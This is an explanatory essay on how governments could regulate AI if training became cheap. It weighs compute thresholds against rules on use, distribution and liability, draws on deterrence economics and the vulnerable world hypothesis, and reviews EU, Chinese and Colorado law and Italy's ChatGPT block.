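# Governing Cheaply Trained AI Through Rules on Use, Distribution and Liability

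## What happens to AI regulation when training becomes cheap

Many proposals for regulating the most capable AI systems begin with hardware. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. The total number of calculations in that process is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The best models need so many that a developer has to run thousands of specialised chips side by side, and buildings full of such chips are hard to hide. Legislators can therefore reach the strongest models without regulating everyone else by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under the rules.

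The approach depends on powerful models staying expensive. It would fail if somebody could train general AI, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work of a skilled person in many fields, on a roomful of ordinary computers. Nobody can do that today. If it became possible, governments would have to rely instead on rules about what people do with AI, pressure on firms that distribute models, and liability for harm. Older technologies that are also cheap to make, such as 3D-printed guns and computer viruses, offer some evidence of how well such measures work.

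### Computing power as a handle

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI through chips. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. A chip, however, is a physical object that only one person can use at a time, and whoever holds it can switch it off.

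Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good target for regulation because outsiders can detect large amounts of it, owners can exclude people from it, officials can measure it, and very few firms make it. A large AI data centre can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 sites of that class existed in 2023. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A government with some control over this supply chain could keep a register of chips, require cloud providers to report large training runs, or cut off access to compute for a developer who breaks the rules.

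The same paper acknowledges weak points in this approach. Finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it, so owners would have to monitor their customers, with some loss of privacy. Whoever allocates chips gains a great deal of power. A narrow model with one dangerous skill may need little compute. The paper also advises governments to exempt small-scale computing from the regime, which is sensible while small computers produce weak models but would also exempt cheap general AI.

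*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to regulate AI by controlling computing power. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread chips too widely to track. Developers could learn to split one training run across many small clusters linked by the internet, though governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power that training requires. Regulators can respond by lowering the compute threshold and monitoring smaller clusters, but only up to a point. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU (the graphics chip in a gaming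 computer) were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

Dangerous models can also spread without cheap training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Some developers publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model is out, controlling it means watching every small cluster that could run it, so Barnett wants governments to prevent such models from being built.

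### How fast the compute requirement falls

Barnett estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The low end comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large amount of text.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), by another researcher at Barnett's institute, gives the high-end estimate. Scher compared the estimated training compute of models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on a composite benchmark. For each capability level, he drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. When he weighted the levels by his own judgement,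 it fell 60-fold a year, halving every two months. He forecast a slower fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, estimates about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Many of the trend lines are fitted to a handful of models, and one implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. His earlier study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods on any given date, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, pointed out that without this assumption the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Developers also tune models to the benchmarks. Still, different methods keep giving estimates of several-fold a year, which Ho doubts is a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by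 Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, compares three estimates, all roughly 3-fold or 4-fold.

The spread matters a great deal for law. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a fall by a factor *R* takes ln *R* / ln *g* years. Take a model that needs 10,000 GPUs today, and ask when a run of the same length would fit on twenty GPUs, or on one:

| Yearly fall | Who estimates it | Years until 20 GPUs suffice | Years until one GPU suffices |
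|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | Scher | 1.5 | 2.2 |

This arithmetic is a forecast only if the rate holds for years and applies equally at every scale. There is good reason to doubt the second condition. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from the MIT FutureTech group, reports that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training came from innovations that help more in larger runs. Ho gives the paper's example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A small developer would therefore gain less than the table assumes. But the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and the paper extrapolates from there to 10<sup>23</sup>, so the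 size of the effect at the frontier is still a guess.

Part of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, but it could not have been made without the larger model. If training gets cheap this way, the first model at each level of capability will still come from a large cluster that regulators can find, and copies will follow. They can follow quickly. Ho gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, which came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months and with less training compute, possibly with a good deal of distillation. This is only one case, and it may make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are, since rivals may match a model's benchmark scores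 before they match the model itself. Still, a lag of months would give a government very little time to respond after a new capability appears in a closed model and before anyone can download it for free.

Discovering better algorithms may also depend on large clusters. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, controlling large clusters would slow the algorithmic progress that makes those controls less effective, at least until someone publishes the result.

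### Byrnes's argument for one gaming GPU

Byrnes thinks these trend lines are irrelevant because they describe large language models. He expects general AI to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one the human brain runs, with its own relation between compute and ability. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asked how much hardware it would take to *run* such a system at the level of a scientist like John von Neumann, a few years after people had learned how to build one.

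Byrnes treats the brain as an upper limit: a machine should not need more computation than a brain to do the same job. A report by Joe Carlsmith had estimated that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals pass through the brain's synapses per second, and had allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each. Byrnes lowers the top of the first range to 10<sup>14</sup> and takes the low end of the second, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. He considers even this generous, because copying the brain's neurons would be like multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying them directly. Running the brain's algorithm directly might save another factor of 100, though he admits he does not justify that figure. For comparison, an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022, does 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP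 per second.

For memory, Byrnes guesses that about a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge a language model holds, and that this would compress to 10<sup>10</sup> bits. The whole cortex would then store around 10 gigabytes, although it has some 100 trillion synapses. The gaming card can read that much from its memory 100 times a second. So he gives 75% odds that a gaming PC from January 2023 could run human-level AI at human speed, and 85% odds that one on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

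The memory step is the shakiest. In 2024 Byrnes conceded that people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books nearly word for word, made 10 gigabytes hard to defend, and he raised his upper estimate to 100 gigabytes. That is more than the 16 gigabytes of GPU memory he had assumed, though he also argues that most memories are inactive at any moment. He kept his headline odds. A commenter on the essay's Alignment Forum version objected that the brain's signals are highly sparse and that GPUs run such circuits in a fundamentally different way, so matching raw FLOP proves little. Byrnes himself worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and will make up for it with scale.

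All of this concerns running a model, but the cost of training seems to matter more for regulation. If governments can police training, nobody will have a model to run at home, and the gaming PC is irrelevant until covert training becomes feasible. Byrnes answers that the weights of any trained system will leak sooner or later, and that adjusting a leaked model takes far less compute than building one. This is a good answer for the period after the first general AI exists, but it doesn't show that the first one will be cheap to train.

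Byrnes says less about training itself. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the brain-compute of one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, had put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million, and Byrnes did not claim to explain the difference. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed that one consumer GPU would also be enough to train from scratch and that tens of thousands of actors could do it, but he did not defend the guess there. His earlier numbers allow a rough check. Twenty years at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second is about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which would occupy a single RTX 4090 for 24 years, or twenty of them for about fourteen months. His extra factor of 100 would cut the time on one card to about three months. Ajeya Cotra's estimate from a human lifetime, which Byrnes discusses in *Brain-inspired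 AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, centres on 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. She then multiplied it by about 1,000 because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. Nobody has measured that multiplier, which accounts for most of the difference between training in a rented office and training in a giant data centre.

Byrnes's view is a hypothesis about an algorithm that no one has found. In a 2024 correction, he came to think that a learning system needs far more storage than the knowledge it ends up with, because it has to keep track of many wrong guesses along the way. That is a reason to expect training to be harder than running. The industry, meanwhile, is buying hardware as if his hypothesis were wrong. Epoch AI counts the specialised AI chips that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as equivalent to two million Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre GPU.

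### The stages at which law can act

Suppose Byrnes is nevertheless right, and five people train a capable general model on twenty gaming computers. Three legal roles matter from here on, and one person can hold all of them. A *developer* trains or modifies a model, a *distributor* passes it on or gives others access to it, and a *deployer* uses it in a product or for a task.

| Stage | What authorities can act on | Do they need to see the training? |
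|---|---|---|
| Research | Publications, funding, the researchers themselves | No, but they need to know who is working on what |
| Training | Chips, data centres, reports of large runs | Yes |
| Release | Tests or notices due before a model goes out | Only if the rule turns on training compute |
| Distribution | Hosting sites, app stores, cloud services | No |
| Use | What a person or firm does with the model | No |
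| Harm | Investigation and prosecution | No |
| Compensation | Lawsuits and damages | No, though a court may ask later how the developer trained the model |

The five begin by reading papers and testing ideas on small models. Barnett suggests that a regime of restraint could track researchers and interview them regularly, which is conceivable while few people can advance the frontier. Byrnes thinks that regulating people who play with toy models and post the results online is so unlikely to happen that it is a waste of time to discuss. Then they train for fourteen months. Their electricity bill is high for an office and unremarkable for a small workshop. They own no data-centre chips and rent nothing from a cloud provider, and if the law asks only about FLOP, their run falls below any threshold written for today's frontier. (Whether legislators should replace such thresholds with tests of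 what a model can do is a separate dispute.)

Outsiders might first notice the model when it is released. If the five sell access through a website, they keep the model on their own machines, can refuse customers, and have an address a regulator can write to. If they publish the weights, a hosting site becomes a distributor within minutes, and strangers start making copies. If they keep the model for themselves, the chain has no release or distribution stage.

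Next, a bookkeeping firm downloads the model and uses it to sort invoices, which makes the firm a deployer. Somebody else strips out its safeguards, which makes that person a developer as well, and uses it to write fraudulent emails to a hospital. A ban on fraud covers the emails regardless of what produced them or how much compute it took, but the sender is hard to find. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone cannot protect against the most severe risks, partly because copies run on so little hardware that no authority can locate them all, and partly because one small deployment can do disproportionate damage. For example, a model needs to design a new pathogen only once, and the design can then spread as a file. They propose regulating development too, through compute. That remedy is unavailable in the rented office, but their objection to relying on deployment rules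 still applies.

It matters more for some harms than for others, though. Police and courts can deal with a loss like the hospital's after the event, and what they learn from the first case can help a second victim. But an investigation that begins after a pathogen is released cannot undo the release. Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring of training may not directly apply to regimes that rely mainly on legal liability, which give much lower assurance. When the hospital does sue, its possible defendants are an anonymous fraudster, a site that hosted a file, and five people whose assets are twenty used computers and the rest of a lease.

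## How much harm a partly enforced rule prevents

Police never catch everyone who breaks a law. A rule on the misuse of AI will probably miss a larger share of violators than most laws do when the developers work in a rented office and the users hide behind anonymous accounts. The useful measure of such a rule is how much harm remains after it has stopped some people and missed others. That depends on how the rule works and, even more, on whether the harm comes as many small losses or as a single disaster.

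### Deterrence

Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out an economic model of why punishment prevents crime. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time on something else. Let Y be the gain from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, and q the probability of conviction. The offender's expected benefit is then

q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

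where U stands for how much a given sum is worth to that person. The number of offences depends on q, on f, and on everything else that bears on the choice, such as honest wages, respect for the law and the returns from other crimes.

Suppose a fraudster expects $20,000 from a batch of emails, has no better use for the time, and cares only about the average outcome. At a 5% chance of conviction, a punishment he considers worse than losing $400,000 will deter him. At 0.1%, the punishment would have to be worse than losing $20 million, which is more than most people have to lose. Court-awarded damages add to f and are subject to the same limit.

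People with experience of the courts tend to think that the likelihood of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. In Becker's model this is true only if offenders enjoy risk. He cites work by Smigel and Ehrlich, who compared seven felonies across US states and found fewer offences where punishment was more likely or more severe, with likelihood usually mattering more. But a crime wave can overload the police and lower the conviction rate, so comparisons like these may overstate how much the likelihood of punishment deters crime.

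Becker added together the damage from offences, the cost of police and courts, and the cost of the punishments, and looked for the policy with the lowest total. Because each further conviction costs money, that policy usually leaves some offenders unpunished. This makes good sense for harms that grow roughly in proportion to the number of offences.

A rule can also prevent harm by people whom punishment would not deter. If a hosting site takes down a model, a would-be fraudster has to spend time or money finding another copy, and some will give up. If a bank holds a suspicious transfer for a day, the fraud may fail even though the fraudster carried out his whole plan.

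### The four terms of expected harm

All of these effects fit into one formula:

expected yearly harm = N × a × s × D

| Term | Meaning | Measures that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of people with access to the means | Pressure on hosting sites and app stores, bans on sharing tools, duties on developers before release |
| a | Chance that each of them makes an attempt in a given year | Criminal penalties, liability for damages |
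| s | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Controls on materials that the harmful use needs, better security at likely targets |
| D | Damage from each success | Early detection, backups, vaccines |

The terms multiply, so cutting any one of them by 90% cuts the expected harm by 90%. Two measures that each halve a different term reduce the expected harm to a quarter, provided that people who evade one measure are no better than anyone else at evading the other.

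*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same breakdown for nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the nine, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale. In seven scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm by increasing all four terms, and none stood out. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, but the pattern suggests that it is risky to rely on reducing a single term. If AI doubled every term, harm would rise sixteenfold, and a rule that then cut access by 90% would still leave it 60% higher than before the doubling.

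The formula counts separate incidents. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), who describe the method behind the cyber estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do not claim that it covers harms that cascade through society over time, such as labour market disruption.

### When one success is enough

Suppose 1,000 people have access, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to cause some harm and succeeding. This chance, p, is a × s in the formula. On average, one of them succeeds each year. A rule that stops 900 of them lowers the average to one success every ten years.

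If the harm is a $1 million fraud, the rule cuts expected losses from $1 million a year to $100,000, and the saving recurs every year. Fraud like this is a diffuse harm, made up of many separate losses, so preventing any one of them is a gain whatever happens to the rest.

Now suppose the harm is a disaster so large that the first one is all that matters, such as an engineered pandemic. The chance that all N people fail in a given year is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

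1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If each of 1,000 people independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 63%. A rule that stops 900 of them lowers it to about 9.5%. Over ten years, however, the remaining 100 people have as many chances as 1,000 people have in one year, so the chance of a disaster within the decade is again 63%. Keeping the ten-year figure at 9.5% would require a rule that stops 99% of people. The rule that prevents nine tenths of the fraud therefore only delays the disaster, from about one year to about ten on average.

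The example assumes a very dangerous world, and partial enforcement does better in a safer one. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate is 0.15% without AI help, and 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. At the higher rate, the chance over a decade is about 10%. A rule that stopped nine tenths of the attackers would reduce it to 1%, which is nearly as good as the result for fraud.

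But his range for the AI case runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. At the top of that range, the chance of an attack within ten years is 75% without the rule and 13% with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median for the AI case was 0.6%. All these figures rest on judgement, since very few such attacks have occurred. The benefit of a 90% rule over a decade therefore depends heavily on an annual chance of attack that experts can estimate only to within a factor of almost a hundred.

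### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if governments banned the materials and punished offenders harshly, many cities would be destroyed, because in a large population somebody would want to use such a bomb out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

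Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half, lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

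Becker's model fails for a sufficiently destructive technology. Bostrom argues that deterrence would then be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught, because some people would accept the punishment.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from technologies that make it easy by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take for a future technology to lead to disaster. It could be one, a thousand or a million. If every order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving their number helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six. By the same reasoning, a rule that stopped 90% of them would reduce their number by one order of magnitude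 and remove between a sixth and a third of the risk.

Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective preventive policing. In one illustration, everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such a system because, he explains, they are already well known.

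In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or any of the other things many people warn about. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", and wants people to look as hard for the hidden downsides of stronger governance as Bostrom looks for its hidden benefits.

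Hanson's demand for data is fair, and past experience does limit how high the risk can plausibly be. If 1,000 capable people each had a 0.1% chance of success a year, the odds of a decade without a success would be about 1 in 22,000, so those numbers are not credible for a capability that has existed for ten years without one. Murray and colleagues likewise note, in their paper on method, that the recent lack of biological attacks sets an upper bound on that risk. But a capability that appeared last year has no such record, and Bostrom is mostly concerned with inventions that nobody has made yet. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against claims that the danger is already rising than against Bostrom's hypothesis.

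Surveillance might also make things worse. Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the number of would-be destroyers is not fixed and that totalitarian rule radicalises people. In the formula, heavy policing may lower N and s but raise a. His main illustration is a scientist in a Liu Cixin novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father, so the size of the effect is unknown.

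### Changing the assumptions

The example with 1,000 people also assumes that they act independently and are equally skilled, and that neither attackers nor defenders improve. The table shows the chance of at least one success over ten years when one of these assumptions changes.

| Assumption | No rule | Rule that stops 900 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | over 99.9% | 63% |
| The only known method may be a dead end for everybody (50% chance) | 50% | 32% |
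| The rule misses the 100 most skilled people | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Everybody's chance of success doubles each year | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Better defences halve everybody's chance each year | 86% | 18% |
| A complete defence arrives after three years | 95% | 26% |

Attempts are not independent when everyone relies on the same method. If that method doesn't work, a thousand attempts are no more dangerous than one, so the formula overstates the risk. People also copy each other, and Bostrom expects one attack to give others the idea. Imitators of a successful attack cannot change the chance of a first success, but a failed attempt that makes the news could, by prompting more attempts.

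Differences in skill are a more serious problem for rules, because the people who evade them are often the most capable. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are amateurs with a 0.01% chance each, and 100 are experts with a 0.91% chance each. A rule that stops every amateur stops 90% of the people but lowers the first-year chance only from 63% to 60%. Some of the people a rule blocks will also find another seller or tool, which is known as displacement. If all 1,000 people instead have an equal 0.1% chance and 300 of the 900 blocked do this, 400 people remain and the first-year chance is 33%, compared with 9.5% without displacement.

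AI may also make everyone more capable over time. If each person's chance of success doubles every year, the 100 people who escape the rule reach a 50% chance of at least one success in three years, compared with seven if that chance stays constant.

Improving defences can turn a delay into real prevention. If defences halve attackers' chances of success every year, most of the danger lies in the early years, when the rule is holding attackers back. Bostrom describes this as a vulnerability that opens with a discovery and closes when protection becomes affordable. He notes that a dangerous technology may at first need specialised equipment and training, so screening the staff of certain laboratories could limit the risk for a few years while governments prepare something more lasting.

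Somebody still has to build the defences, and Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. He suggests new financial instruments, or a tax on technologies that harm third parties, possibly including AI. Bostrom doubts that every danger has an affordable defence, and thinks nuclear weapons may lack one. Without a defence, the 90% rule in the example leaves a 63% chance of disaster within one decade and 86% within two.

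## Rules on uses and on offering AI to the public

The EU, China and the US state of Colorado all have AI rules that apply regardless of how developers trained a model. A use-based rule depends on what someone does with an AI system. For example, a rule might apply when a company uses a model to rank job applicants. The company then has to comply, and under some laws so does the firm that sold it the software. The regulator may learn of a breach from a rejected applicant, the company's records or the seller's report of a fault, and can then fine the company or order it to stop.

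A government can also regulate the act of offering AI to the public, regardless of what customers do with it. In the formula for expected harm, such a rule mainly reduces the number of people with access, while a rule on uses mainly makes people with access less likely to attempt something harmful.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers.

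The EU AI Act's list of banned practices has applied since February 2025. Nobody may sell or use AI to predict from a personality profile alone whether a person will commit a crime, to exploit the weaknesses of children or disabled people in ways that seriously harm them, or to build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public places only in a few situations. Software that infers emotions from faces is illegal in an office or a classroom unless it serves a medical or safety purpose, but a shop may use it if it meets the rules for high-risk systems. The newest ban, on AI-made child abuse material and intimate images made without consent, still allows providers to develop the technical capability, according to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

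The high-risk class covers uses in hiring, education, credit, policing, border control, the courts and critical infrastructure, along with AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider certifies its own compliance. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to supervise the system, and keep the logs.

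None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body. The EU says it postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

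Once the duties apply, regulators will have several ways to learn of a breach. Providers must register most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Authorities can demand documents, and anyone can complain. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, and for most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures. A start-up with €200,000 in revenue could be fined at most €14,000, even for a banned practice. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which would probably hurt the start-up more than the fine.

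### China's filing before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot, and the regulator expects the filing before launch.

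A technical document from February 2024 set out the tests for the filing. Providers were to write at least 2,000 test questions, have people check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90% were acceptable. The risks it lists are mostly forbidden political speech, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, so a model could pass and still be good at writing malware. A firm that builds an app on a model another firm has already filed goes through a simpler local registration.

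The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train any model, and a factory can run it on its own machines, without filing anything under these rules. Baidu, the Chinese search company, released its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 to users with invitation codes. It opened the service to the public on 31 August, two weeks after the Measures took effect.

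Public apps have to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so an unfiled model is fairly easy to spot. Regulators can order a provider to correct or suspend its service, and can have foreign services blocked. If a provider finds that a customer is using the service for something illegal, it has to restrict or cut off that customer and report them. Regulators can then learn about users they could not otherwise see, at least as long as those users rely on somebody else's server.

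### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024, Colorado passed what its supporters billed as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, but it repealed the law on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect. The 2024 Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to carry out yearly impact assessments. Businesses complained about its breadth and cost, and a federal court had blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Its replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

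The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when software processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The deployer has to tell people beforehand that it uses such software. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. They can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers have to give deployers documentation on intended uses, known limitations and the categories of training data.

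Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Colorado's consumer protection statute counts each affected consumer as a separate violation, so an employer that wrongly screened 500 applicants could in theory owe $10 million. The law exempts developers who build and use a system only for research, or only inside their own company. It also exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets it for these decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them.

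### Regulating the use or the model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known case against regulating models in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious part on a web page that the model is never shown. A model could refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails. It makes more sense to put the defence where the context is visible, such as in the software that scans incoming mail.

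Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, make a similar argument with cars. A fleet of small Fiats driven at 90 mph by inexperienced teenagers is more dangerous than heavy pickup trucks driven carefully at 10 mph, and the same traffic laws apply to both. They point out that a small model in a hospital can do more harm than a huge one in a research laboratory. They wrongly say that the EU Act uses compute to decide which systems are high-risk. That class depends on use, and compute matters in the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. They propose asking developers to disclose what data they trained on, so that a rating body can say which uses a model suits. That could work for a company that wants a good rating, but five people in a rented office would have no reason to take part.

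Rules of this kind fit general AI poorly because it has no fixed use. The EU Act relies heavily on the intended purpose that the provider states, and the Omnibus uses it again in its new definition of a safety component. The provider of a general assistant can state a purpose that includes no high-risk use. If an employer then uses the assistant to pick job candidates, the Act treats the employer as the provider, with all of a provider's documentation and testing duties, although the employer knows far less about the model. Colorado's exemption for chatbots works similarly, since a sentence in the terms of use moves most of the responsibility to the customer.

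The rules also affect companies across the whole economy. The Colorado legislature had to exclude calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and spam filters, because a definition broad enough to cover every harmful decision also covers ordinary office software. Law firms now write guides to these statutes for companies whose worst likely offence is an unfair credit score. But someone who wants to design a pathogen is not on any list of regulated deployers and already faces far heavier penalties under criminal law, so an extra fine for using AI would hardly affect that person's decision.

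In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe accepts that many safety measures belong where people deploy a system, but thinks others make more sense at the level of the model. Phishing is a favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor because the text is harmless by itself and the victim's mail server has a chance to block it. A pathogen design is itself dangerous, and there may be no comparable filter between the model and the victims. So O'Keefe seems right about the most severe harms. But the government can act on the model only if it can find a developer or distributor.

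### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after responding to the authority's concerns. The authority used privacy law, but a regulator could issue the same order for a breach of an AI statute.

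*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) was the first analysis of Italy's ChatGPT block, published within weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France before and after the block. They subtracted the change in the other two countries from the change in Italy over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences, to remove the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered.

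That halving was a drop of 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4%, and the total number of actions on GitHub did not fall. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a revised paper that replaces the first, used over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the block with four working days after it. It found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of code. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers that they could not recognise. Experienced users closed fewer reported problems.

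A later study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a larger and longer loss. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, with Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in the middle. Losing ChatGPT lowered the study's measure of coding output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a period for studying software development, because people build software over repeated rounds of writing, testing and review. The longer window is a good reason to give their estimate more weight, though it may also pick up other changes in Italy during those months.

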